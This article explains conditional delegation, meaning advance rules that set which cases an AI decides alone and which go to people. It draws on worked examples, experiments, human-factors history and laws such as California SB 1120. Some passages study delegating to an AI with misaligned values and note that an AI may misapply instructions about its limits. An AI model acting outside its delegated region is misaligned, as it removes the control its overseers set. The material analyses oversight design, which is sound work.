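# Conditional delegation: rules that decide which cases an AI handles and which go to people

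## What conditional delegation is and where the idea came from

Conditional delegation is a way of sharing decisions between people and an AI system. Someone states in advance the conditions under which the AI decides alone, and every other case is handled differently, usually by a person. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) named the arrangement in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, which dealt with moderating online comments. The underlying question of which work to give to machines and which to leave to people is much older. Psychologists were arguing about it in 1951 in relation to autopilots and telephone exchanges.

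### Four ways to divide a queue

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a week and has an AI system that can approve or refuse them. If people decided every claim, at an assumed three minutes each, the work would take 500 hours a week, or twelve to thirteen full-time staff. Under full automation, the AI would decide all 10,000, and nobody would look at a claim before it was paid.

A fixed allocation splits the work the same way regardless of what is in each claim. The AI might handle the first 6,000 claims that arrive each week and people the remaining 4,000. Or the work might be split by task, with the AI reading the receipts on every claim and people making every payment decision.

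The fourth way does look at the individual claim. The insurer writes a rule, "if the claim is under $200, the AI decides", and ordinary software applies it to each claim as it comes in. If 7,000 claims fall under the limit, the AI settles those and people handle the other 3,000. The hours of work are not very different from the 6,000/4,000 split, but the rule sends every very large claim to a person, whereas the AI would get some by chance if it took the first 6,000.

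### The terms

The sentence about $200 is a delegation rule, which pairs a condition with the action it triggers. The claims that the current rules send to the AI make up the delegated region. Coverage is the share of all claims in that region, here 70 percent.

Cases that no rule covers get the default action, which at the insurer is review by a person. Lai and colleagues mention sending such cases to a different model instead, and in their own study, comments outside the rules got no action. Doing nothing by default requires no labor but leaves every problem outside the rules unaddressed.

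The trustworthy region is the set of cases on which the AI is reliable enough to decide alone. The insurer chooses the delegated region and should make it match the trustworthy region, which is hard because it has to discover where the AI is reliable. If the AI misreads handwritten receipts, and small claims often come with them, the $200 rule delegates cases it shouldn't. If the AI is excellent on windshield claims, which mostly cost more than $200, the same rule sends people cases the AI would have gotten right. How reliable the AI must be also depends on the stakes, so an error rate that is acceptable for taxi fares may be too high for hospital bills.

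When an AI's job is to flag cases, the usual measure is precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If it marks 500 claims as fraudulent and 400 of them are, its precision is 80 percent, even if it missed most of the fraud.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model or rule was built on and the cases it is now applied to. Suppose the insurer starts selling policies in a second country, where receipts are in another language. The wording of the rule stays the same, but the AI may be trustworthy on fewer claims than before.

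A delegation rule determines which cases go to the AI, but the AI still has to judge each one. Moderators on Reddit can already use a tool called AutoModerator to report every comment containing a chosen word. Lai and colleagues' version of such a rule reports a comment if it contains the word *and* the model predicts that it is toxic. The word only identifies the comments on which to trust the model. This allows rules that wouldn't make sense with the word alone. For example, a rule using "you" was productive on Wikipedia comments because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary remarks addressed to someone.

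Case-by-case assistance is similar to conditional delegation, but the AI only advises on each case and a person makes every final decision. The insurer's staff would still decide 10,000 claims a week, with a recommendation beside each one.

Deferral uses a score threshold or a trained routing model to pass individual cases from the AI to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes the trained kind as a "rejector", a function that uses each case and the model's output to choose whether the model or the person makes the prediction. Such a function may well route cases better than any written rule about dollar amounts, but it has no written condition that people can read and approve beforehand.

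### Why set the conditions beforehand

The simplest reason for conditional delegation is the volume of decisions. Lai and colleagues accept that a judge deciding on bail should look at every case, with or without advice from a model. In comment moderation, a single decision has limited consequences, but the number of decisions makes the work difficult. Checking each AI output as carefully as if deciding the case afresh saves no time, and a person who checks much faster than that may not be checking at all. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that approval is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and has real power to overrule the recommendation. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not really control.

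Lai and colleagues describe the human agency in conditional delegation as "proactive", meaning that people exercise control before the model handles any live case instead of only reacting to its output. They had tried the alternative when they ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, where it reported comments it predicted to be toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because so many of the reports were wrong. Delegation rules provide an option between using such a model for every case and switching it off.

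Another reason to delegate by rule is that people can read the rule. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) observe that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules rather than each individual action, and they want the same for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools). Their running example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. International trips, visa risks and larger increases go to a person. A manager or auditor can read this rule and object to it before anyone flies, but could not do this with a neural network's weights. Their framework is conceptual, with no data from a deployed system. They also caution that an action inside the boundary is authorized under the policy, but the policy may still be a bad one.

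Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that the amount of oversight should adjust to the task. When uncertainty is high, they prefer ad hoc escalation to people over checkpoints fixed in advance. This is a fair objection to fixed rules, because people can only write rules using distinctions they have already thought of. But some of what Tomašev and colleagues want to adjust for is easy to write down. They want stricter treatment of irreversible actions, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than of drafting an email, and "if the action is irreversible, ask a person" works as a rule written in advance. The disagreement seems to be mostly about cases that no one foresaw, where the outcome depends mostly on the choice of default action.

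### From Fitts's list to delegation rules

Histories of the idea usually start with a report on air-traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). In it, ten psychologists tried to work out what a future control system should leave to people. They compared human abilities with those of the machines of the day and produced a list of eleven entries, now known as the Fitts list.

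| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
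| Judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues qualified the list by saying that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build, and machines can now do much of what the left-hand column lists. The bigger problem for conditional delegation is that the list compares whole functions, not individual cases. An insurer who followed it literally would give arithmetic to the computer and judgment to people for all 10,000 claims, with no way to separate a taxi fare from a disputed hospital bill. Later researchers raised a similar objection, arguing that a task need not be assigned permanently to either a person or a machine.

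The 1951 report also contains an argument about monitoring that has held up better. One of the four designs it considers is automatic control with a human standing by to take over. Fitts and colleagues thought this might often work badly, because people with nothing to do for long stretches become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Taking over in an emergency also requires understanding the traffic just before things went wrong, which a bored observer doesn't. Fitts and colleagues proposed having machines monitor people instead, for example by stopping a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They wanted further tests of the claim that people monitor poorly, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute it. If the claim holds, it is a reason to give people a smaller number of cases to decide themselves, rather than have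 them watch an AI decide everything.

For decades afterward, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes, research mostly assigned a task to either the person or the machine. Levels of automation allowed for arrangements in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, as part of their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 10 the machine acts without needing approval, while at level 7 it acts on its own but must report what it has done.

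Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then divided a system's work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each class can have its own level, so designers no longer had to assign one level to the whole system. The insurer's AI could collect and analyze documents without supervision while a person keeps the decision to pay. But levels still belong to functions. Designers can use the model to set decision selection at a low level, but it gives them no obvious way to set it at level 10 for claims under $200 and much lower for the rest. Research on adaptive automation did let control shift during operation, but typically in response to the operator's workload or performance or to conditions in the environment, rather than to a property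 of the case itself.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, found that the ten levels describe how much a machine may do without asking, but very little about which jobs it is doing. The four classes of function help, but they are coarse. Miller, who designed control systems for unmanned aircraft, proposed describing automation the way one describes a subordinate, by the breadth of the task handed over, the resources that come with it, and the authority granted over each. The subordinate could have full authority, have to inform the supervisor, have to wait for approval, or have no authority, and this could differ between parts of one mission. In one of his examples, which is nearly a delegation rule, a subordinate who can make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must send every decision over $100 up for approval.

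In 2007, Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this into what they called delegation interfaces. They modeled these on a sports team's playbook, in which a coach names a play and trained players know what to do. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes the prototype, in which an operator planning a mission for unmanned combat aircraft picks a play such as "Airfield Denial" and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. An automated planner fills in the rest or reports that no workable plan exists. The operator can get a plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or take more control by specifying the mission down to individual maneuvers.

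Calling a play is an instruction for one occasion, given by someone who is present. Miller's other device, the "policy", is closer to conditional delegation. A supervisor issues policy statements well in advance, to cover circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate, and software evaluates each one as a rule against the current situation. One application allocated battlefield communications bandwidth according to a commander's priorities. However, these statements rank outcomes as better or worse rather than identifying the situations in which the machine can be trusted. Miller requires supervisors to know their subordinate's capabilities and limitations, and to give it closer instructions where they doubt its abilities, but he offers no procedure for finding those limitations. That may have been tolerable for a planner that used a task model written by its own designers. It is a bigger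 problem for a neural network trained on 70,000 comments, because its developers cannot tell where it fails without testing it.

Lai and colleagues centered conditional delegation on people's search for cases where a model can be trusted. People look at how the model behaves on a slice of the data, such as all comments containing a given word, and decide before deployment whether to trust it there. Earlier work on delegation in moderation relied on the model's predicted probabilities. Lai and colleagues instead defined the boundary by features of the input, so a moderator can read it. They also ran what was, to their knowledge, the first controlled experiment on the idea, in which 240 crowdworkers wrote rules that made the model more precise than it was alone. The experiment did not include human review of the comments that fell outside the rules, and its bonus scheme did not penalize workers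 for toxic comments that the rules missed.

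## When a rule beats full automation, a fixed division or human review

Lai and colleagues' experiment does not show whether a rule does better than human review of every case, because nobody reviewed the comments outside the rules. Answering that question for a particular job requires five numbers: the share of cases the rule covers, the AI's accuracy inside and outside the rule, and people's accuracy inside and outside it.

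### The accuracy of a rule

Write c for the coverage, a₁ and a₂ for the AI's accuracy inside and outside the delegated region, and h₁ and h₂ for people's accuracy in the same two places. The AI decides the share c and people decide the rest, so:

accuracy of the rule = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·h₂

Full automation scores c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₂, and human review of everything scores c·h₁ + (1 − c)·h₂. Subtracting each from the first line gives:

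gain over full automation = (1 − c)·(h₂ − a₂)

gain over human review = c·(a₁ − h₁)

The rule and full automation differ only on cases outside the region, which the rule sends to people. The rule's advantage over full automation therefore depends only on how much better people are than the AI on those cases. Its advantage over human review depends only on how much better the AI is than people on cases inside the region.

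Suppose a city office receives 10,000 applications for parking permits, of which 6,000 are renewals, and adopts the rule "if the application is a renewal, the AI decides". The AI gets 97% of renewals right but only 79.5% of new applications, or 90% overall. Staff get 93% of renewals and 90.5% of new applications right, or 92% overall, and spend two minutes on each application.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Mistakes | Staff hours |
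|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 92.0% | 800 | 333 |
| AI decides everything | 90.0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI decides a random 60% | 90.8% | 920 | 133 |
| AI decides renewals (the rule) | 94.4% | 560 | 133 |
| AI decides new applications instead | 87.6% | 1,240 | 200 |

The rule is more accurate than either staff or the AI alone, so it achieves complementary performance, and it saves 200 hours. A random split can't beat both, whatever the percentages, because its accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's 90% and the staff's 92%. At the same coverage c, the rule's advantage over a random split is c·(1 − c) times the difference between the AI's lead over people on one side of the boundary and its lead on the other. Here the AI leads by 4 points on renewals and trails by 11 on new applications, a difference of 15 points, and 0.24 × 15 gives the 3.6 points in the table.

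In the last row the office has the same staff and the same AI but gives the AI the wrong 40% of the work. The result is worse than either would manage alone. (A fixed division by task, with the AI reading documents and staff deciding, falls outside this arithmetic because both contribute to the same case. An office would have to measure it separately.)

### What mistakes, reviews and the rule itself cost

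Accuracy counts all mistakes equally and leaves out the cost of staff time. Suppose staff cost $30 an hour, so each human decision costs $1, while each mistake costs $20 and running the AI costs next to nothing. Sending a renewal to the AI instead of staff then saves $1 of staff time plus 4% of $20 in mistakes, or $1.80 in total. Sending a new application to staff instead of the AI costs $1 but avoids 11% of $20 in mistakes, for a net saving of $1.20. For all 10,000 applications, staff and mistakes together cost $26,000 under human review, $20,000 under full automation and $15,200 under the rule.

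If a mistake cost less than about $9, the office should automate everything, because staff time would cost more than the mistakes it prevents. The AI also doesn't have to be as accurate as staff on renewals. At $20 a mistake, its error rate on them could be five percentage points higher than theirs before delegation cost more than human review.

Staff and the AI may also make different kinds of mistakes. Staff make 420 mistakes on renewals and the AI makes 180, but suppose the AI's are mostly wrongful refusals that lead to appeals, and its mistakes cost an average of $80 each. The total is $14,400, the same as the combined cost of staff mistakes ($8,400) and staff time ($6,000), so the rule saves nothing over human review. It might still save money if the office let the AI approve renewals but not refuse them.

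Someone also has to find the region, which means checking a sample of decisions against correct answers, and then write and test the rule. Call this one-off cost F, the cost of a human decision r and the cost of a mistake L. Then:

break-even volume against human review = F ÷ [c·(r + L·(a₁ − h₁))]

break-even volume against full automation = F ÷ [(1 − c)·(L·(h₂ − a₂) − r)]

The savings per incoming application, in the square brackets, are $1.08 compared with human review and $0.48 compared with full automation. If F is $12,000, the rule pays for itself after about 11,100 applications if the alternative is human review and 25,000 if it is full automation. The office should plan on 25,000, because full automation is the cheaper alternative here. Reaching that number takes about ten weeks at 10,000 applications a month, but more than four years at 500 a month, and the AI will have changed by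 then. If audits cost another $2,000 a month, the office needs about 4,200 applications a month just to cover them.

### Why average accuracy can't reveal a region

Suppose an AI and a group of people each get 90% of cases right, with 98% on one half and 82% on the other. If they are strong on different halves, a rule that gives each its stronger half gets 98% right. If they are strong on the same half, dividing the halves between them still gets 90%. An organization that knows only the averages can't tell whether such a rule would help.

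Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a real case of this in fact-checking. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing the probability that GPT-4o, without web access, gave to each statement being true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and following the AI every time would have scored 73.3%. But when the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it.

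So the researchers used cut-offs on the AI's probability to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. They tested this and other arrangements on new participants, collecting 80,000 judgments.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide everything, no AI advice | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything, with AI advice | 72.3% | 45 |
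| Rule; people see the AI's probability on their cases | 74.9% | 20 |
| Rule; people don't see it | 74.7% | 16 |

The times in seconds are averages over all statements, including the automated ones. The rule did best, but it beat full automation by only 1.6 points, and showing people the AI's probability added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that it was usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a person with AI advice.

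Without seeing the AI's probability, people were right on about 64% of the statements that the fact-checking rule left to them, well below their 68.9% average. This is presumably because statements that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Using people's average accuracy in the formula in place of h₂ will therefore probably overestimate how well a rule will perform. The hand-off can also change h₂ directly. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made more false negative errors when they knew that the AI had abstained.

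Sometimes there is hardly any group of cases that people handle better than the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with crowdworkers on questions from eight datasets, covering knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI got 68.9% right, and the crowdworkers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the crowdworkers right on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. Routing by the AI's confidence reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. A rule that assigned whole datasets to the AI or to people would have done no better. People were ahead on only one of the eight datasets, by 50 correct answers to 49, so sending them that dataset would have gained one correct answer in 952.

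Confidence-based routing beat both people alone and AI alone in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which studied only the fact-checking of AI-generated sentences. This fits the formula, since the benefit of routing depends on whether people outperform AI on some cases, which may well vary by task.

People also have to be able to tell whether a case falls in the rule's region when it arrives. In Greenwood, Levy and colleagues' *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), people who choose whether to delegate can't see every relevant factor, so they sort cases into categories by what they can see. If the AI does badly on forged documents and nobody can spot a forgery at intake, the rule "if the document is genuine, the AI decides" is useless, even though its a₁ would be excellent if people could apply it.

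### What is left when the AI improves

Suppose a new model halves the permit office's AI error rate everywhere, to 1.5% on renewals and 10.25% on new applications. Accuracy rises to 95% under full automation and 95.3% under the old rule. Under the rule, staff still spend 133 hours on new applications, but they now prevent 30 mistakes instead of 440. Unless a mistake costs more than about $133, the office should drop the rule and automate everything, or look for a smaller group of new applications on which staff are still clearly more accurate than the AI. The rule's gain over human review, however, has grown from 2.4 points to 3.3.

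Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar calculation on their fact-checking data in an August 2026 revision, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Accuracy under full automation rose from 73.3% to 86.4%. The share of statements that the best rule sends to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the rule's accuracy gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Letting people decide every statement with the new model's advice would yield only 83.0% accuracy, because people would overrule correct answers. These are predictions that combine the new model's answers with the behavior of participants from 2024. They also rest on imperfect labels. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's supposed errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

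A more capable AI might instead choose when to involve a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Takes the Lead?*, using a small maze where an AI and a person each control a figure and share one target. Only one figure moves per turn, and the AI chooses which. The AI sees the whole map, while the person sees only the area around their own figure. The researchers varied whose figure started closer to the target.

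GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B, which solved nearly every maze alone, gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person was closer. When the person wasn't closer, these models took the first move themselves at least 95% of the time. Command R, which solved 22% of mazes alone, gave the person the first move 42.5% of the time when the person was closer and 55% of the time when the distances were equal.

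Command R would probably have done better to hand nearly every move to the person, wherever the figures stood. When it did involve the person, it recommended a direction, although its directions were right only about half the time when it played alone. The weakest model therefore had the greatest need for someone else to set the division of work. But the evidence is thin, because the study tested only four models on one kind of maze, and the human players were four of the paper's authors.

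### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Most experiments on human-AI teams test advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

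The result depended heavily on who that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one research team, two of which had these results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
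| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic above. A person with advice must choose in each case between the AI's answer and their own. If they choose well, the result is like the rule's 94.4%. If they choose badly, it can be worse than the person or the AI would do alone, as it was when the permit office gave the AI the wrong 40% of cases.

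A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Only three experiments fixed a division of labor in advance, and they divided subtasks rather than cases. They showed a gain of 0.22 over the better partner, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a sizable loss to a large gain. The headline result is therefore evidence against human review with AI advice, at least where the AI is the stronger partner, but it provides very little evidence about conditional delegation.

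The meta-analysis may also understate the value of advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Studies with feedback showed somewhat better results (0.12 against −0.17 without it), but neither figure clearly differs from zero and no study had varied feedback experimentally.

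*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is an update that covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract data. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, so better models have not eliminated this shortfall. Results were better where people and AI divided the labor, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the labor may differ from the others in many ways, and they want controlled experiments to test it.

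### Delegating to an AI with somewhat different aims

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when to delegate to an AI whose values differ from one's own. In their model, a "principal" decides whether to hand choices to an "agent". Each has beliefs (probabilities) and values (utilities), and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The principal is unsure what the agent believes and wants.

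Under universal delegation, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself, in every possible decision problem. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires near-perfect agreement. If the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer it too.

The proof starts with one possible type of agent that would pick act B where the principal, knowing the type, would prefer act A. It then constructs a problem with two options that match A and B if the agent is of that type and are identical to each other otherwise. Delegating this problem leaves the principal worse off. Since universal delegation covers every problem, a single disagreement rules it out.

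Delegating particular kinds of problem is much easier to justify than delegating every problem. The principal weights each possible mistake by its stakes and by how likely that problem is to come up, and delegates if the agent's expected total is no higher than her own. Suppose the problem is always whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent's forecast is always 60% or 40%, and she believes that 60% means rain is certain and 40% means it is impossible. If the ticket's price is 45 cents, buying on her own judgment earns her 5 cents on average, while the agent buys only when it will rain and earns her an average of 27.5 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the agent turns the ticket down even when its forecast is 60%, although she would want the ticket if she knew that forecast. Without the forecast she would turn it down too, and delegating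 this kind of bet is never worse than deciding herself, whatever the price.

The agent in the rain example shares the principal's values, so that example covers only a difference in beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues give a second example in which the values differ, but it contains an error. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so the principal leaves it shut. The agent can rule out one wrong value before choosing, but it cares about the square root of each gain or loss, so it counts a $400 loss as −20 and a $225 gain as 15. The paper adds a $50 fee for the agent and concludes that the principal should still delegate, but its twelve equally likely outcomes add up to a loss of $25.

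Without the fee, delegating earns her an average of $22.92 a box, compared with nothing when she decides alone. An agent with the same information who shared her values would earn her $29.17, so the misalignment costs her $6.25 a box, which is less than the information is worth. The argument therefore holds if the agent charges less than $22.92 each time.

Delegation may also change which problems come up, because an AI may have options that a person lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call this the AI's "reach". Better options can justify delegating to a misaligned agent, and more dangerous options can rule out delegating to a well-aligned one.

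Some of the assumptions matter more for narrow delegation than for universal delegation. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not have consistent preferences, and argue that this only makes universal delegation harder to justify. That seems right, but it also weakens the case for narrow delegation, because an AI whose preferences shift with context may not behave on live cases as it did in tests. The principal also needs to know how likely each problem is, and this may change as people react to the rule. If applicants learn that the AI decides renewals, some will disguise new applications as renewals. The principal also needs probabilities for the agent's possible preferences. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning by trial and error whether delegation is worthwhile, but acknowledge that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

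The theorem is also a weaker argument against full automation than it may appear. Herrmann and colleagues say it helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable, but it concerns handing over every conceivable decision. An office that lets an AI decide all its parking permit applications has delegated only one narrow kind of problem. Whether it should keep the new applications for staff depends on how much better staff are at them and how serious a mistake would be.

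## How a delegation rule is written and applied

A condition, an action and a default are enough for the insurer's single $200 rule. With more than one rule, the insurer also needs an order of precedence for claims on which two rules disagree. It also needs a way to enforce the rules, so that the AI can't settle claims assigned to people.

### Three claims and three rules

Suppose the insurer adopts these rules, with review by a person as the default:

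- **Rule A:** if anyone was injured, a person decides.
- **Rule B:** if the claim is under $200, the AI decides.
- **Rule C:** if the customer has already made three claims this year, a person decides.

A customer who has made three claims since January asks for $140 for a cracked phone screen. The software looks up the facts that the rules refer to (amount, injuries, earlier claims) and tests each rule. Rule A doesn't match. Rules B and C both match, but B sends the claim to the AI and C sends it to a person.

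If the software reads the list from the top and stops at the first match, the AI decides. Swapping B and C would send the same claim to a person. Alternatively, any rule that sends a case to a person could take priority, which would make the order irrelevant. Lawyers often apply the more specific of two conflicting rules, but that doesn't work here because neither condition is a narrower version of the other.

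If 300 of the week's 7,000 small claims come from such customers, and none involve injuries, the first method delegates 7,000 claims and the second 6,700. The second is safer when many people edit the rules, because adding another rule that sends claims to a person can only reduce the number the AI handles. But if editors want to return some of those claims to the AI, such as windshield claims from frequent claimants, they have to rewrite rule C because they can't add a separate exception.

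The next claim is for $450 of lost luggage, with no injury and no earlier claims. It matches none of the rules, so it goes to a person by default. If the default were the AI, rule B would be pointless, because the AI would get every claim that A and C didn't reserve for people.

The amount in the last claim is blank because the receipt is in a foreign currency. Some software treats a blank as zero, which is under $200, so the AI might decide a $5,000 claim. The insurer can avoid this by delegating a claim only when every fact the rules use is present.

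Enforcement is strongest when the software that applies the rules also controls the payments. The AI then can't pay the luggage claim, whatever it concludes. Instructing the AI to leave large claims alone is weaker, because it may misapply the instruction. Neither method helps if customers can manipulate the facts. Someone with a $600 loss could file four $150 claims, and rule C would catch only the fourth.

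### What a condition can refer to

The insurer wants the AI to settle claims where a mistake is unlikely or cheap. It could write that policy in at least five ways:

| The condition refers to | The policy in that form | What it can express | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the input | "If the claim is under $200 and the receipt is printed, the AI decides" | Categories that anyone can check before the AI runs | That a claim looks ordinary but is hard for the AI |
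| The model's score | "If the AI is at least 95% confident, it decides" | Doubt about an individual claim of any type | That the AI is confident and wrong |
| The model's answer | "If the AI would approve, it pays; otherwise a person decides" | That wrongful refusals are worse than wrongful payments | A limit on what a wrongful payment costs |
| Stakes or reversibility | "If we can undo the decision within 30 days, the AI decides" | A limit on harm, even in unforeseen cases | Whether the AI is any good at the task |
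| The setting | "If the policy is domestic and an adjuster is on duty, the AI decides" | Where and when to switch delegation off | A difference between two claims in the same setting |

If the condition refers to the input, customers and managers can usually work out in advance who will decide a claim, but they can't if it refers to the score. The same score threshold may also select different claims after the insurer updates the model.

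A condition on the model's answer can reveal that answer to the people who review the remaining cases. If the AI pays every claim it would approve, reviewers receive only claims it would refuse, so they know its answer before opening the file, even if the screen doesn't show it. The insurer could hide the answer by mixing in some claims the AI would have approved, but this would take extra staff time.

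A rule can also combine conditions, such as "if the claim is under $200 and the AI would approve it, the AI pays". This keeps any wrongful payment by the AI under $200 and ensures that software alone never refuses a customer. If the AI would approve 90% of the 7,000 small claims, coverage falls from 70% to 63%.

### Rules that a model has to interpret

Some conditions are easy to state but hard to reduce to database fields. Examples are "if the claim is routine, the AI decides" and "if the customer seems distressed, a person decides". A language model can apply such rules by reading the file, but it will sometimes misread the case or take the rule to mean something its author didn't intend.

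The permit office's rule gave 6,000 renewals to the AI and 4,000 new applications to staff, which led to 560 mistakes. Suppose the forms don't state which kind they are, and a model that sorts them gets 5% of each kind wrong. Staff then decide 300 renewals, on which they are 4 points less accurate than the AI, and the AI decides 200 new applications, on which it is 11 points less accurate than staff. That adds 12 and 22 mistakes, for a total of 594, which is still far fewer than the 800 staff would make if they decided everything.

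This assumes that the sorting errors are random. In practice, the applications that the sorting model misroutes may well be those that the AI decides badly. If the AI got only half of the 200 misrouted applications right, and staff were as accurate as before, the total would be 653. Applicants may also word their applications to steer the sorting model, which is harder to do with a dollar limit.

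An organization can often have people interpret a rule's terms once, in advance. Medicare's WISeR program, discussed below, covers certain services that are prone to waste or fraud. Judging whether a service is wasteful requires interpretation, but the program's operational guide lists the billing codes that need review and, for some services, the diagnosis codes that bring them within the program. Software can then check the codes without needing a definition of "wasteful".

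### The conditions under which a car drives itself

Driving automation relies mainly on conditions about the setting. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016, uses the term "operational design domain" for the specific conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, places and times of day. A manufacturer might design a feature for divided highways in dry weather and daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour.

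The domain is the condition in the delegation rule. At Levels 3 to 5 of the standard's scale, the action is to have the car perform the whole "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and responding to other traffic, but not choosing the destination. At Level 2, the person has to supervise even inside the domain, which is closer to human review of everything.

A $140 claim stays under the $200 limit while the AI processes it, but rain can start halfway through a trip. The standard therefore also covers the "fallback", meaning what happens when the car leaves its domain or the system fails. At Level 3, the system asks a person to take over, so someone must be ready to drive. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop itself. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes the difference from the passenger's side. On some trips you must drive when prompted,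 to keep the trip safe, and on others you need to drive only if you want to reach your destination. Two cars with the same domain can therefore be at different levels. At Level 5, the system has no such limits on where and when it works.

J3016 classifies systems but doesn't establish that a car is safe within its declared domain. The terms that describe a domain also need definitions, because "heavy rain" can't serve as a condition until the car can detect it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a guide with a common vocabulary for this purpose (AVSC, 2020).

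### Laws under which software may approve but not refuse

California's SB 1120 bases its delegation rule on the outcome of a decision. The law governs how health insurers use software to review requests for care, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Under its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so.

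The law's list of forbidden actions doesn't include approval. The next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, but it refers back to a provision that covers only denials and changes. Software therefore appears free to approve, though a strict reader could argue that approvals need a clinician too. The ban also doesn't cover refusals on grounds other than medical necessity, such as lapsed coverage.

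Under the law, a denial sent to a doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Regulators can inspect the software and fine insurers for each failure to follow the rules. Insurers normally have five business days to decide after receiving the information they need, or at most 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger. These deadlines stop insurers from leaving a request undecided to avoid issuing a denial.

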